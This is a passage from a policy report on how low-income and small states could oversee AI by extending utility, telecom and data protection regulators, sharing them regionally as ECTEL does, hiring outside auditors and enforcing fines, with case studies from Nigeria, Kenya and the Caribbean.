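| Niger | Multi-sector regulator, ARM | Replaced from the early 2010s by separate regulators for telecoms and energy |
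| Guinea-Bissau | Separate communications regulator | Replaced in 2010 by a new regulator for information and communication technology |
| Senegal | Separate regulators for electricity and telecoms | Electricity regulator extended to other energy, including gas, in 2021 |

Aubert and Laffont's advice suggests that the poorest country would share one regulator across fields and the richest would have separate ones. Instead, Niger, the poorest of the five, separated its regulators, and Cape Verde, the richest, shared one. Population may explain Cape Verde's choice, since a country of about half a million people has few specialists at any income. Niger's choice is harder to interpret. A government may split an agency because it has failed or because each minister wants his own regulator.

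Cape Verde also needed outside help to run its shared agency. According to PPIAF (2011), the government asked for support in 2006, and the resulting programme included training for ARE's staff. Sharing an agency reduces the number of experts a country needs, but the country must still get the initial expertise from somewhere else.

The Gambia's PURA has a broad mandate. *Legal & Regulatory Perspectives* (Da Costa, 2007), a presentation by the agency's communications manager, lists telecoms, broadcasting, electricity, water, sewerage and transport among the fields that PURA's 2001 Act covers. He gave it at a workshop on cybersecurity, which is not one of the fields listed. New digital duties tend to go to agencies that already have engineers and a travel budget, and PURA could acquire AI in the same way without a decision by Parliament.

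### Caribbean plans to widen existing regulators

In 2016, the technology site ICT Pulse reported that the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Jamaica all planned to give existing regulators more responsibilities. The region's telecom regulators had brought competition and lower prices, and governments hoped to use successful regulators instead of creating new ones. ICT Pulse thought an established agency would avoid many early mistakes and that new work would add only incremental costs. It also warned that one utility often takes most of a shared agency's attention while the others wait, and that a single approach to regulation would not suit every utility.

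The Bahamas added electricity to its communications regulator's work. In 2017 the Cayman Islands combined their communications regulator, electricity regulator and fuel inspectors in one office, OfReg. In 2020 the islands' auditor general published a critical review of how OfReg was run and whether it gave value for money. Jamaica's utility regulator already covered more than one industry. The government planned to merge the spectrum agency into it, but the two were still separate years later.

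The Cayman Islands are small and rich, which makes them about as good a place as any to share staff across fields, but they still had trouble making their merged agency, OfReg, work. The islands' AI taskforce has been considering two other offices as hosts for AI oversight. Islands this small could also share a regulator with neighbouring countries.

### Which skills transfer to AI

A utility regulator's lawyers could do much of an AI overseer's legal work from the first day. They know how to demand records, how to respond when a company sends only some of them, and how to write an order that an appeal court will uphold. Staff who run hearings on electricity prices can also run hearings on refused loans, because both require giving each side notice of the case, a chance to reply and a decision with reasons. Lawyers and hearing staff are also the people US commissions share across sectors.

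Procurement staff can help too. If their regulator has tendered for consultants, they know how to specify the work and check for conflicts of interest. They could draft the standard inspection clause that ministries need in their contracts for AI systems.

Statistical skills mostly carry over between fields. An engineer planning test drives to measure mobile coverage and an inspector checking the X-ray program both have to work out how many measurements are enough. Suppose the program misses a third of tuberculosis cases. To estimate that share to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, the inspector needs about 1.96² × ⅓ × ⅔ ÷ 0.10² ≈ 85 confirmed cases. If one in a hundred people screened has the disease, the inspector needs records for about 8,500 people. To compare men and women with the same precision for each group, the inspector needs 85 cases from each, or records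 for about 17,000 people.

The engineer can do that calculation, but confirming which of the 17,000 were ill takes laboratory tests and clinicians, and the regulator has neither.

Measuring bias requires judgement of a kind that utility work rarely does. An inspector who examines the trader's lender could compare men and women by how often the lender approves them, how often it refuses those who would have repaid, or how often approved borrowers default. These comparisons can conflict. If the lender approves the same share of men and women, but the women it approves default far less often, it has probably turned down women who were better risks than some of the men it accepted. The inspector has to decide which comparison the law requires, and be ready to defend that choice when the lender's experts prefer another.

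Testing a model also differs from approving a handset because the inspector has no published standard to check the model against. To test a credit model, she might submit the same application many times, changing only the applicant's number of SIM cards, to see when the decision switches from approval to rejection. She would have to repeat the test after each update. For a chatbot that gives advice in several languages, she would need speakers of each language who could tell bad advice from awkward wording.

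A statistician from the tariff department could probably learn these tests in a few months beside someone who already does them, but a radio engineer with no training in statistics would need much longer. Henten and colleagues thought that a shared agency should organise its staff by skill and form mixed teams for each task, because organising departments by industry would save little. One group of statisticians would then serve phones, power and AI. They would see more kinds of problems, but the head of the group would still have to decide which field's work came first.

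### What a small AI unit might cost

Utility regulators save money most reliably by sharing premises and administration, and a simple budget shows how much those savings matter to a small team. It compares a unit inside an existing regulator with a separate office that has its own head, board and support staff, much like a small version of Kenya's proposed commissioner. Both have two inspectors. All figures are assumed, in US dollars a year, for a low-income country that exempts its specialists from civil service pay scales.

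| Item (all figures assumed) | Unit inside an existing agency | Separate office |
|---|---|---|
| Head | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| Two inspectors at $36,000 | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| Two caseworkers at $14,000 | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| Lawyer at $30,000 | $15,000 (half-time) | $30,000 |
| Accounts, personnel and office staff | $10,000 (share of the host's staff) | $70,000 (five people) |
| Board of five part-time members | None | $25,000 |
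| Rent, computers, vehicle, yearly audit | $25,000 | $85,000 |
| Outside experts and tests | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| **Total** | **$250,000** | **$440,000** |

The separate office has eleven full-time employees, while the unit inside an existing agency has five and half of a lawyer's time. Inspectors and outside tests cost $132,000 either way, which is 53 percent of the unit's budget and 30 percent of the office's. Even the unit is a large addition to an agency of forty people, which is about the size Smith gives for the multi-industry commissions of the smaller US states.

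If parliament gave the existing agency the full $440,000, the $190,000 saving would pay for five more inspectors, raising the total from two to seven. The agency could then lend five to other departments and still do as much inspecting as the separate office. But a finance ministry is more likely to keep the saving. The unit would then have only two inspectors, and lending one to an electricity price review would halve the inspecting it can do. Sharing staff therefore improves oversight only if the unit keeps some of the money saved.

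If each had twenty inspectors and nothing else changed, the unit would cost $898,000 and the office $1,088,000, making the office only 21 percent more expensive instead of 76 percent. The cost case for sharing is therefore strongest for a team of two and much weaker for the sort of authority a middle-income country might build.

The AI unit's $250,000 also needs a funding source. Smith notes that laws usually cap a regulator's levy, and gives 0.5 percent of turnover as the cap for telecom regulators in Argentina, Peru and Venezuela. If phone companies in the example country turn over $150 million a year, also an assumption, such a levy raises at most $750,000, and the AI unit would take a third of that. A multi-industry agency normally charges each industry for its own regulation plus a share of the common costs, but AI deployers include clinics, schools and ministries, which no levy covers.

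Phone users would then pay for inspecting hospital software. Hellerstein and colleagues' *Single-Sector Versus Multi-Sector Regulatory Framework* warns regulators not to use telecom income for other sectors unless the law allows it. Parliament could explicitly allow this up to a ceiling, or fund the work from the budget. Registration fees on large deployers could cover part of the cost, but Malawi's experience with data protection fees suggests that this money may take years to arrive.

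Data protection authorities show how underfunding can weaken small, separate offices. Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson's 2022 report *Understanding the Challenges Data Protection Regulators Face*, based on discussions with regulators in Africa and Latin America, describes small budgets and skeleton staffs. Lack of money limited the regulators' ability to recruit experts, investigate, and take on large technology companies. Underfunded authorities often lost independence too, because the ministry that housed them also controlled their budget.

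Putting an office inside a ministry to save money can do lasting damage. In 2000, Argentina's president cited budgetary reasons when he vetoed the part of the data protection law that would have given the authority a director whom the Senate had to approve. The government set up the authority the next year as a directorate of the justice ministry, and the minister could dismiss its director like any other employee. Eduardo Bertoni, who led the authority from 2016 to 2020, recounts in the report's foreword that this did not change until 2017. Argentina then moved data protection into a new agency for access to information, which had its own budget and a head whom the president could not dismiss without the agreement of Congress.

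The authority still shared an agency after 2017, but with an independent body that did related work. A government that wants these savings for AI oversight should look for a similar host and protect the AI unit inside it. The statute could set a minimum number of AI posts, give the unit its own budget line, and require the agency to publish each year how many of those posts were vacant and how many days the unit's staff spent on other work.

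## Sharing regulators and experts across borders

Protecting an AI unit's posts by statute helps only if the country has people to fill them. Pollitt and Stern (2009) write in *Human Resource Constraints for Electricity Regulation in Developing Countries* that one of them advised the telecom regulator of a small, well-governed African country. The advisers learned at the outset that they could not propose hiring 25 or so accountants, because that would have been half the country's accountants.

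Pollitt and Stern measured this burden by dividing a regulator's staff per industry by the number of people, in millions, who had finished post-secondary education. Jamaica's utility regulator had 28 staff for three industries, and about 200,000 Jamaicans had finished post-secondary education, so the burden was 46 staff per industry per million graduates. In a country of 100,000 people with the same share of graduates, 7.8 percent, an AI team of five would come to about 640 per million, fourteen times Jamaica's burden.

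A state with thin regulatory capacity can share a regulator with its neighbours, hire outside experts for the difficult work, or rely on assessments made in a larger country. It still needs an agency at home that can demand records and issue orders.

### How the Eastern Caribbean shares a telecom regulator

In May 2000, five island states (Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines) created the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL) by treaty. ECTEL was the first regional telecom regulator in the world, according to *Regionalising Infrastructure Reform in Developing Countries* (Kessides, Noll and Benjamin, 2010).

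| Body | Its work |
|---|---|
| Council of Ministers | Directs ECTEL's board; approves the yearly work plan and budget |
| Directorate, the regional office | Designs common policies and licensing rules; gives technical advice |
| National commission in each state | Handles licensing, collects fees, settles disputes, inspects equipment, enforces the rules |

Each national commission draws its powers from its own state's telecom act, as ECTEL's *Report of the Chairman of the Board of Directors* (2015) explains. An operator in St Vincent therefore answers to the national commission, the NTRC, under an act of St Vincent's parliament.

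This arrangement kept the national offices and their costs. According to the NTRC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the commission has 15 people, including an intern, and spent about EC$2.5 million (US$910,000) on running costs in 2025. If the other four commissions cost as much, the five states spend about US$4.6 million a year before paying for the Directorate. The ministers approve one consolidated budget for ECTEL and all the commissions, according to Searchlight (2023), a Vincentian newspaper. That makes it harder for a single minister to underfund a commission, but the NTRC still lists insufficient funding from ECTEL among the threats it faces.

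ECTEL's early results were impressive. Before the reform, the British company Cable & Wireless had a monopoly and a guaranteed return of 15 percent on its investments, and its exclusive licence in St Kitts and Nevis was due to run until 2024. The five governments agreed in 1998 to renegotiate, and the monopoly ended in 2001. By the end of 2004, new companies held nearly 40 licences. Mobile subscriptions across the five states rose from 2.3 per 100 people in 2000 to about 63 in early 2004, and the price of a call from St Vincent to the United States fell from EC$4.90 a minute to EC$1.65.

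Mobile phones were spreading quickly almost everywhere in those years, and competition would have lowered prices even without a regional regulator. The main benefit to ECTEL's members was probably bargaining together, since an island of 50,000 people would have found it much harder to reopen the company's licence on its own.

More recent reports are less favorable. The NTRC describes a duopoly that does not clearly serve consumers, inadequate control of the dominant companies' prices, and an outdated law. Searchlight reported that ministers had received an update on a new Electronic Communications Bill for the member states, and the NTRC was still waiting for legal reform in its 2025 report. States that share a regulator may each have to pass every legal change separately, which is a good reason to put AI test methods in guidelines that the ministers can approve together.

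An AI version of ECTEL could put three inspectors in the Directorate. At the $36,000 salary assumed for the small AI unit, each state would pay $21,600 a year for its share, less than the cost of hiring one inspector itself. If the trader lived in Kingstown, St Vincent's capital, she would complain to the NTRC. The NTRC would get the lender's records, send them to the Directorate for testing, and then decide what to order. If lenders on all five islands rented the same model, the Directorate would have to test it only once, although each island might need its own sample of borrowers.

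### Why local lobbies lose influence

Kessides and colleagues argue that regional regulation also weakens domestic lobbies, and they compare it to trade policy. When a government sets tariffs one product at a time, the firms that make the product lobby hard, while each buyer has too little at stake to object. Negotiations with other countries over many products involve more interests, so one industry is less likely to get its way. Similarly, a company that dominates one country is only one of several interests trying to influence a regional regulator.

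*Can supranational infrastructure regulation compensate for national institutional weaknesses?* (Auriol, Estache and Wren-Lewis, 2017) models this argument formally. Suppose five countries each have one big lender, and each lender would gain $100,000 from a rule letting it refuse people without giving a reason. If a lender can win the rule from a national regulator by spending $30,000 on lobbying, it will do so. If a regional regulator instead sets one rule and weighs all five countries equally, the same spending moves the decision only a fifth as far, so the lender gains $20,000, less than it spent. Each lender would also rather let the others pay for lobbying. This protection disappears if the lenders agree to split the cost.

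This protection also disappears if the firm doing the lobbying operates in every member country. A foreign provider that rents its model to lenders in all five countries would gain $20,000 in each, or $100,000 in total, from one $30,000 campaign, and has as much reason to lobby a regional regulator as a national one. Regional regulation therefore protects better against local deployers, such as a development bank backed by a minister, than against foreign providers.

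Kessides and colleagues add that a new government cannot rewrite a regional regulator's rules alone, and would have to give up the other benefits of cooperation to escape them. Some governments are willing to do that. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in January 2025.

### When members differ too much

The five ECTEL states are small islands with similar legal systems and a common currency, but countries in many other regions differ more. *Supranational Infrastructure Regulation* (Estache and Wren-Lewis, 2012) warns that a regional regulator may serve its largest members when countries differ greatly in size. Nigeria, which has more than half of the people in ECOWAS, once threatened to cut off its electricity trade with Niger to help its own national power company, though this would have hurt both countries. A regional AI regulator for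 West Africa could similarly face pressure to regulate Nigerian software firms leniently.

Another risk is that uniform rules may suit some members and not others. For example, a country with reliable courts might do well with a broad duty to use AI fairly, while its neighbour needs a list of specific duties that a magistrate can check. Estache and Wren-Lewis also doubt that governments will shrink their national agencies to staff a regional one. If governments don't, the region's few specialists may be spread more thinly than before. National officials who no longer make the decisions may put less effort into collecting information, and can blame the regional office when something goes wrong.

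How much power members should hand over depends on how alike they are. Kessides and colleagues describe four models, which would work as follows for AI.

| Model | Powers of the regional body | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised harmonisation | Makes binding decisions and punishes breaches | Orders lenders in every member state to stop using a faulty model |
| Separated jurisdiction | Regulates only what crosses borders | Deals with the foreign provider, while national agencies deal with lenders |
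| Centralised policy, national implementation | Issues policies that members must turn into law | Requires each state to give people a human review |
| Decentralised harmonisation | Gives advice, training and non-binding guidelines | Publishes a method for testing credit models |

The West African Telecommunications Regulators Association is close to the last model. Very different countries can use that model safely, but it helps only those whose own agencies can act on the advice.

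A regional regulator needs a national partner with the power to inspect and issue orders. In the Eastern Caribbean the obvious partner is the telecom regulator, because it already works with a regional office. A region with a common data protection law would do better to use its data protection authorities.

### What regional bodies had for AI by late 2026

ECTEL wanted to protect people from AI but had no mandate to do so. At a February 2026 meeting, its chairman, Konris Maynard, said that ECTEL was "critically placed" to protect consumers as AI advanced, according to NevisPages' *Council of Ministers Reaffirms ECTEL’s Role in Safeguarding Consumers Amid Emerging Technologies* (2026).

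Data protection could give ECTEL a role in overseeing AI. In 2025 the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States and the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank began work on a regional data protection framework. According to the NTRC, the main unsolved problem is how to pay for the authority that would enforce it. The NTRC suggests a regional fund with annual contributions from large platforms such as Facebook, Netflix and Google. It also wants the coming review of telecom law to make ECTEL and the national commissions responsible for data protection. These are proposals, and the fund could take a long time to fill because it depends on foreign companies agreeing to pay.

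Regional banking supervision already works. The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank supervises banks in eight countries and territories, and West Africa's monetary union has a banking commission for its eight members. Both could examine a bank's credit model as part of ordinary supervision, without an AI law. The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank would be less help to a trader in Kingstown who borrows from an app-based lender instead of a bank, because national agencies supervise most non-bank lenders in the region.

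The African Union endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, but the strategy does not bind member states. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a plan for an Africa AI Council to coordinate work on AI. Neither step created a regulator that could hear complaints. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024.

Binding regional rules on AI in Africa would probably take many years. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it came into force only in 2023, after the fifteenth country ratified it. ECOWAS adopted a binding act on data protection in 2010, but Liberia and Sierra Leone still had no data protection law a decade later. A government choosing a host agency now should not count on a regional AI regulator.

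### Hiring outside auditors and experts

A regulator can hire outside experts without a treaty. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Tremolet 2007) drew on a 2004 World Bank survey that 51 agencies answered, according to the Water Knowledge Hub (*Outsourcing Regulation*). Nearly all regulators hired contractors for some of their work, and the more developed ones seemed to do so more, probably because a regulator needs some expertise to write a contract and judge the results.

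Contracting out suits work that comes in bursts. Utility regulators are busiest during price reviews, which typically happen every five years, and an AI overseer would need a chatbot specialist for only a few weeks at a time. Tremolet found that contracting out can save money and show what a task really costs, but that tight budgets and a shortage of suppliers limit it. The shortage would be worse for AI because few independent auditors have worked on systems in poorer countries.

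Tremolet advises regulators to build long-term relationships with experts, to avoid paying each new one to learn about the country. Suppose an audit takes 30 days at $1,000 a day, and a newcomer spends ten of those days learning how local lenders and mobile-money records work. Hiring the same expert for three audits would cost $70,000, instead of $90,000 for three different experts. But an auditor who expects more work may avoid findings that embarrass the government. The regulator could reduce this risk by hiring the auditor for a fixed term of several years and publishing each audit.

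Estache and Wren-Lewis point to other risks. A regulator that contracts out its technical work may never build up its own staff. Ministers may also find it easier to influence the regulator, because its staff no longer know much more than the ministers do. When a donor pays for the expert, the expert may favour the donor's companies or recommend rules that worked in a very different country.

The state also has to decide whether the outsider's conclusions are binding. Tremolet found that handing major decisions to a contractor can make regulation seem less legitimate, even if it brings in skills the regulator lacks. A panel of foreign experts might judge well whether a model discriminates against market women, but a domestic court or parliament would have trouble holding the panel to account. Non-binding advice is safer, and a regulator will find it hard to ignore if it is published.

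A government can also create an overseer by contract before it passes a statute. The World Bank's *Regulatory Systems and Sector Overview* describes agreements with utilities that set up an outside board to monitor performance and recommend prices, and later transfer the board's powers to a statutory regulator. An education ministry could do the same when it buys a program to allocate school places. The contract would name a panel, require the company to give it records every year, and transfer the panel's role to the AI overseer once one exists. If the contract lacked these clauses, the overseer could add them only with the company's agreement.

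A data protection authority or sector regulator would be a good partner for hired experts if it can obtain a lender's records and lawfully pass them to a contractor. It also needs at least one employee who can write the questions and spot a poor answer. For public-sector systems, the national auditor would be a better partner because it is used to hiring specialists and does not answer to the ministry that bought the program.

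### Relying on another country's assessment

Medicines agencies in small countries often rely on larger agencies' reviews when they approve a drug. An AI overseer could rely on a foreign certificate in the same way, but it would first have to find out who did the assessment. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a credit-scoring model will usually assess the model itself and sign a declaration. Outside bodies mostly check biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices. The EU has also delayed these rules for high-risk systems, so other states will have few assessments to rely on for some time.

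A good assessment would still save a small state a lot of work. It should cover the system's intended purpose, the data the provider used, how often the system makes mistakes and which groups the tests covered. An official with no training in machine learning could then see that the provider had tested a credit model only on salaried Europeans, and ask for evidence that it works for market traders.

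Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, advise African customers not to accept a vendor's risk classification without question, because the way a customer uses or modifies a system can change how it is regulated. For example, a hotel's booking chatbot may be low-risk, but using the same software in a clinic to decide which patients need a nurse is much riskier. An assessment of the English version is also weak evidence of how well the chatbot would understand a patient describing chest pain in Chichewa. Okoro and Radeljić add that customers may have trouble getting the vendor's documents because of intellectual property, security or weak contracts.

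Even a careful foreign assessment needs a local check. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended software as an alternative to a human reader for tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays in people aged 15 and over. But each country has to choose the score above which patients get a laboratory test, because the best cut-off varies from place to place. Small countries may have too few patients to do this alone. The inspector needed 85 confirmed cases to estimate the share of cases missed. A country that finds ten a year would need more than eight years to collect them, while five such countries sharing their X-rays would need less than two.

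Foreign warnings are often more useful than foreign approvals. An approval may not hold for a different population, but a software fault found in one country is likely to exist wherever people use the same version. Auriol and colleagues show how regulators gain from sharing their findings. If five agencies each have an independent 30 percent chance of finding a fault in the same model, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. The agencies could share such findings through a mailing list, without a regional regulator.

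A sector regulator that can stop a product, such as a medicines agency or central bank, is the best national agency to act on foreign assessments. Parliament could let it suspend an AI system as soon as a trusted foreign regulator reports a serious fault, and keep it suspended until the provider shows that the fault does not affect local users. Where there is no sector regulator, as in many schools and welfare offices, the data protection authority could do this for systems that use personal data.

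## Whether the agency can enforce its decisions

An order to suspend a faulty AI system protects people only if the company obeys it. To enforce its decisions, the agency has to find the violation, have legal power over whoever committed it, and impose a sanction that costs more than the violation earned. If the company appeals, the agency has to win in court. Finally, it has to collect the money or check that the company has complied.

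If any step fails, the lender pays nothing. If each of the five steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, all five succeed about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), so a $100,000 fine costs a lender $33,000 on average. If the agency collects only one fine in ten instead of eight, the average cost falls to about $4,100, and a lender that earns $10,000 from the violation will probably carry on. A small agency should therefore work on its weakest step, which is often not the size of the fine.

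### Finding violations

People complain about harms they can see. *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* (Juma and Faturoti, 2025) reports that Kenya's data protection commissioner received more than 1,000 complaints and formally admitted 555, 54 percent of them about digital lenders. Six of the complaints, all made within 40 days, alleged that a company called Mulla Pride bombarded people with calls and texts about other people's loans. The commissioner fined it 2,975,000 shillings, about $20,000 at the time. The trader's friends could complain too if her lender started calling the numbers in her contact list. But neither she nor her friends could see that the lender's scoring model treats women worse than men.

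Audits can find such faults, but they are rare across the global South. The few that Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe show that outsiders can learn a lot from ordinary records. In Brazil, Eticas examined 2,874 hospital records from Robot Laura, a program that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Among the patients aged 18 to 39 whom the program flagged, it was right about 68 percent of the men but only 39 percent of the women. In Buenos Aires, two civil society groups sued over the city's facial recognition system, and a court ordered technical examinations. The law allowed officials to use the system only to search for people on a list of fugitives, but the examinations showed that they had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on it. The court declared the system unconstitutional in 2022.

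Even a completed audit may give a regulator nothing to act on. Eticas delivered its audit of the child-welfare model in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. The model's developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children by risk, yet at the threshold that triggered alerts, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families.

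Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and donors to require an independent evaluation of every AI system they pay for. This would help a small agency a lot, provided the funder also had to publish the results or send them to the agency. It would do little about private lenders, which rarely need a donor's money. To oversee those lenders, the agency needs the power to demand records and at least one person who can analyse them.

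### What twenty data protection laws allow

Data protection laws are the best guide to the enforcement powers poorer states already have. In *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws*, Raji, Wilder and colleagues (2025) examined these laws in 20 African countries as they stood in March 2024.

| Provision | Laws that clearly have it, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Organisations must register with the authority or notify it | 20 |
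| Criminal penalties | 20 |
| Orders or fines that the authority can impose itself | 17 |
| A right for injured people to sue | 13 |
| Power over organisations based abroad | 11 |
| Periodic compliance audits | 10 |

The authority's power to act without a court matters most in a state with slow courts, and 17 of the 20 laws grant it. The researchers could not determine whether the laws in Lesotho, Uganda and Zimbabwe do. In Nigeria, Somalia and Zambia, the authority can license outside experts to provide compliance services, which would suit an agency with two inspectors.

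The laws are often unclear. When three researchers coded them separately, their agreement scored only 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.77 after they compared notes and decided to count only explicit provisions. Some of the difficulty came from translated texts, and the study covers only laws available in English. Still, if three trained readers can disagree about whether an authority may impose a fine, a company can argue in court that the authority has no such power.

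The maximum fine depends heavily on whether the law uses the lower or the higher of a fixed sum and a share of revenue. Kenya's maximum is the lower of 5 million shillings and 1 percent of turnover. Nigeria's maximum for organisations it classes as of major importance is the higher of 10 million naira and 2 percent of yearly revenue. A lender with a turnover of $20 million therefore risks a fine of up to $39,000 in Kenya and $400,000 in Nigeria. Juma and Faturoti warn that large firms in Kenya may treat the fine as an operating cost, and suggest adding a daily fine while a violation continues.

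Inflation can also make a fine nearly worthless. Argentina's data protection law of 2000 set a maximum fine of 100,000 pesos, then worth $100,000. By 2022 it was worth barely $500, according to the authority's former head in Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson's report. Parliaments can avoid this by tying the maximum to turnover, or by following Malawi, Nigeria and Somalia, where the authority can make an organisation give up the profit it earned from the violation. That profit keeps up with inflation, although the agency will need an accountant to prove the amount.

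### Nigeria's fines against MTN and Meta

Nigeria has imposed some of the largest fines in Africa, and their outcomes differ widely. In October 2015 the telecom regulator, the Nigerian Communications Commission, fined the mobile operator MTN 1.04 trillion naira (about $5.2 billion), or about 200,000 naira for each of the 5.1 million unregistered SIM cards it had failed to disconnect on time. The violation was easy to prove, because a SIM card is either registered or not.

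The regulator soon cut the fine to $3.4 billion and then raised it to $3.9 billion, according to ITWeb Africa's *MTN Nigeria settles fine* (2016). Nairametrics reports that the regulator considered the stability of the telecom sector. MTN went to court, then withdrew its case and made a "good faith" payment of 50 billion naira in February 2016. The two sides settled that June for 330 billion naira, according to MTN Nigeria's accounts (2020). This was about $1.67 billion, or 32 percent of the original fine.

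MTN paid the rest in six instalments of 30 billion or 55 billion naira over three years (TechCentral 2016), and BusinessDay reports that it completed the payments. Nigerian inflation was above 10 percent throughout, so the later instalments cost the company less in real terms than their face value. MTN also agreed to list its Nigerian business on the local stock exchange, and did so in May 2019.

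Few regulators have collected so much from one company. MTN could hardly leave, because its masts, customers and licence were all in Nigeria. But the original fine was roughly a year's revenue for its Nigerian business, and a fine that could ruin the largest operator was never likely to be enforced in full. It brought the federal government into the negotiations, and a telecom regulator is least independent when the government is involved. With a smaller fine that it could defend to the end, the regulator might have kept control of the decision.

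Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, faced action from three Nigerian agencies. The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) investigated WhatsApp's new privacy policy with the data protection authority for 38 months. The FCCPC accused Meta of sharing users' data without permission and treating Nigerians worse than users in countries with similar laws. According to ARTICLE 19's *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024), Meta offered a remedy in April 2024, which the FCCPC judged inadequate. That July, the FCCPC fined Meta $220 million and ordered it to change its practices.

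On 25 April 2025 the competition and consumer tribunal upheld the FCCPC's $220 million fine against Meta on appeal, added $35,000 in costs and gave Meta 60 days to pay, as Onyekachi (2025) reports in *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 Million fine*. Meta warned that it might reconsider operating in Nigeria, according to MFWA's *Meta threatens to exit Nigeria after $290m fine for ‘violations’*. The FCCPC replied that Meta had paid larger penalties in Texas and Europe without threatening to leave, Technology Times reports. It is unclear whether Meta has paid the fine.

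The Nigeria Data Protection Commission also brought its own case against Meta, over advertising based on users' behaviour. In February 2025 it fined the company $32.8 million and issued eight orders. Meta sued, arguing that it had not had a fair hearing. A judge refused to suspend the orders, but the commission settled in October before he ruled on the case. The terms stayed secret until Premium Times obtained the court papers. The commission cancelled both the fine and the orders, according to allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026). Meta paid only the commission's legal fees and promised its "best endeavours" to improve. In a third case, the advertising regulator had also fined Meta, according to Techpoint Africa (2025).

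The cancelled orders may have been a bigger loss than the money. One would have stopped Meta from collecting data about non-users from its users. The trader's lender collects data the same way when it copies her contact list. The commission's spokesperson defended the settlement as a way to correct breaches without harming business, but Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, pointed out that the law already required what Meta promised.

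Both agencies faced the same company in the same year, so Meta's size cannot explain the difference. The FCCPC could defend its case before a specialist tribunal and had already turned down a weak offer. The data protection commission faced an ordinary court and an untested argument about its procedures. Parliament could strengthen a new agency's position by setting out the hearing procedure in the statute. It could also copy India, where a company must deposit a quarter of a competition fine before it can appeal. If an agency does settle, the statute should require it to publish the terms, so that it has to explain any order it gives up.

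### Companies with people or equipment in the country

Kenya's action against Worldcoin shows what a regulator can do when a foreign company has to operate locally. The project, run by the company Tools for Humanity, gave people digital tokens worth about $50 for a scan of their irises. The data protection commissioner told the company to stop in May 2023. It was still scanning crowds of Kenyans that summer, until the interior ministry suspended the project in August and police raided a warehouse. The police dropped their investigation in 2024.

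The Katiba Institute, a legal rights group, brought the case that led to the decisive ruling. In May 2025 the High Court found that Worldcoin had collected the data unlawfully, without a proper impact assessment or valid consent. It gave the company seven days to delete the data under the commissioner's supervision. A deletion order is harder to enforce than a fine in one respect, because the commissioner cannot easily check whether copies remain on a server abroad.

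The commissioner's first order had little effect, but the ministry's suspension worked. Worldcoin needed scanners, staff and shopping centres to collect iris scans, and the police could find all of them. A foreign provider can offer a scoring model without any of these. The case is therefore limited evidence about enforcement against AI providers, but it does show the value of having the police or a ministry willing to help.

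In July 2025, Uganda secured its first criminal conviction under its data protection law, against a director of a digital lender who had used personal data without consent. The director received a prison sentence. WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) reports the case, citing a study by the payments company Yellow Card. Raji and colleagues had not come across any criminal prosecution under the 20 laws they examined, which included Uganda's.

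The threat of prison frightens directors whom a small fine would not, and the state does not have to collect any money. But the agency needs a prosecutor, who must prove the case to a criminal standard. That is feasible when a lender uses data without consent. It would be very hard to prove that a director was criminally responsible for a credit model that was unfair to women, since the director could plausibly say that nobody had noticed. AI laws should reserve prison for people who lie to inspectors or destroy records.

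### Orders against government offices

Regulators do act against the state. Brazil's data protection authority imposed most of its first sanctions on public bodies, according to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), which compares website privacy rules in several countries. The law bars the authority from fining public bodies, so it issued warnings and corrective orders. Its first fine, imposed on a small telemarketing firm in 2023, was 14,400 reais (about $3,000).

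South Africa's Information Regulator can fine government departments. It fined the justice department 5 million rand for failing to obey an order, and in late 2024 it fined the education department the same amount for refusing to stop publishing school-leaving results in newspapers. In January 2025 the regulator asked a court to block publication, but the judge found that the matter was not urgent, and newspapers published the results.

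Eswatini's telecom regulator fined a public fund for road accident victims 150,000 emalangeni, about $8,000, in 2023. That year, Côte d'Ivoire's telecom regulator formally warned the ride-hailing app Yango and ordered it deactivated over possible recording of conversations in cars. These two cases slightly improve the thin enforcement record of telecom regulators that took on data protection.

Government offices seem to obey less readily than firms do. An African regulator told Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson that banks and insurers were registering as the law required, while compliance was low within government. Another regulator described a health department that had to delete or anonymise its COVID-19 contact-tracing data within six weeks of the end of the emergency. The department asked for another month and still had not done so. These are anecdotes, and nobody has compared how often public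 and private bodies obey orders.

Fining a department moves public money from one account to another, and the officials responsible lose nothing. An order to stop using a program has more effect, but only if somebody enforces it. A law could name the senior official who must carry out the order, so that a judge can hold that person in contempt. The finance ministry could also refuse to renew the software contract until the regulator confirms that the department has complied.

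### Foreign providers with no local office

Many laws cover foreign companies on paper, but few agencies can enforce them against those companies. A former Latin American regulator told Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson that Google usually responded to decisions by saying the country's laws did not apply to it. Collecting payment could be difficult even after a court had ruled against the company. Richer countries have much the same problem with AI. Schwab and colleagues found that, outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they studied imposes a binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it. Instead, the duties fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms that a regulator already supervises.

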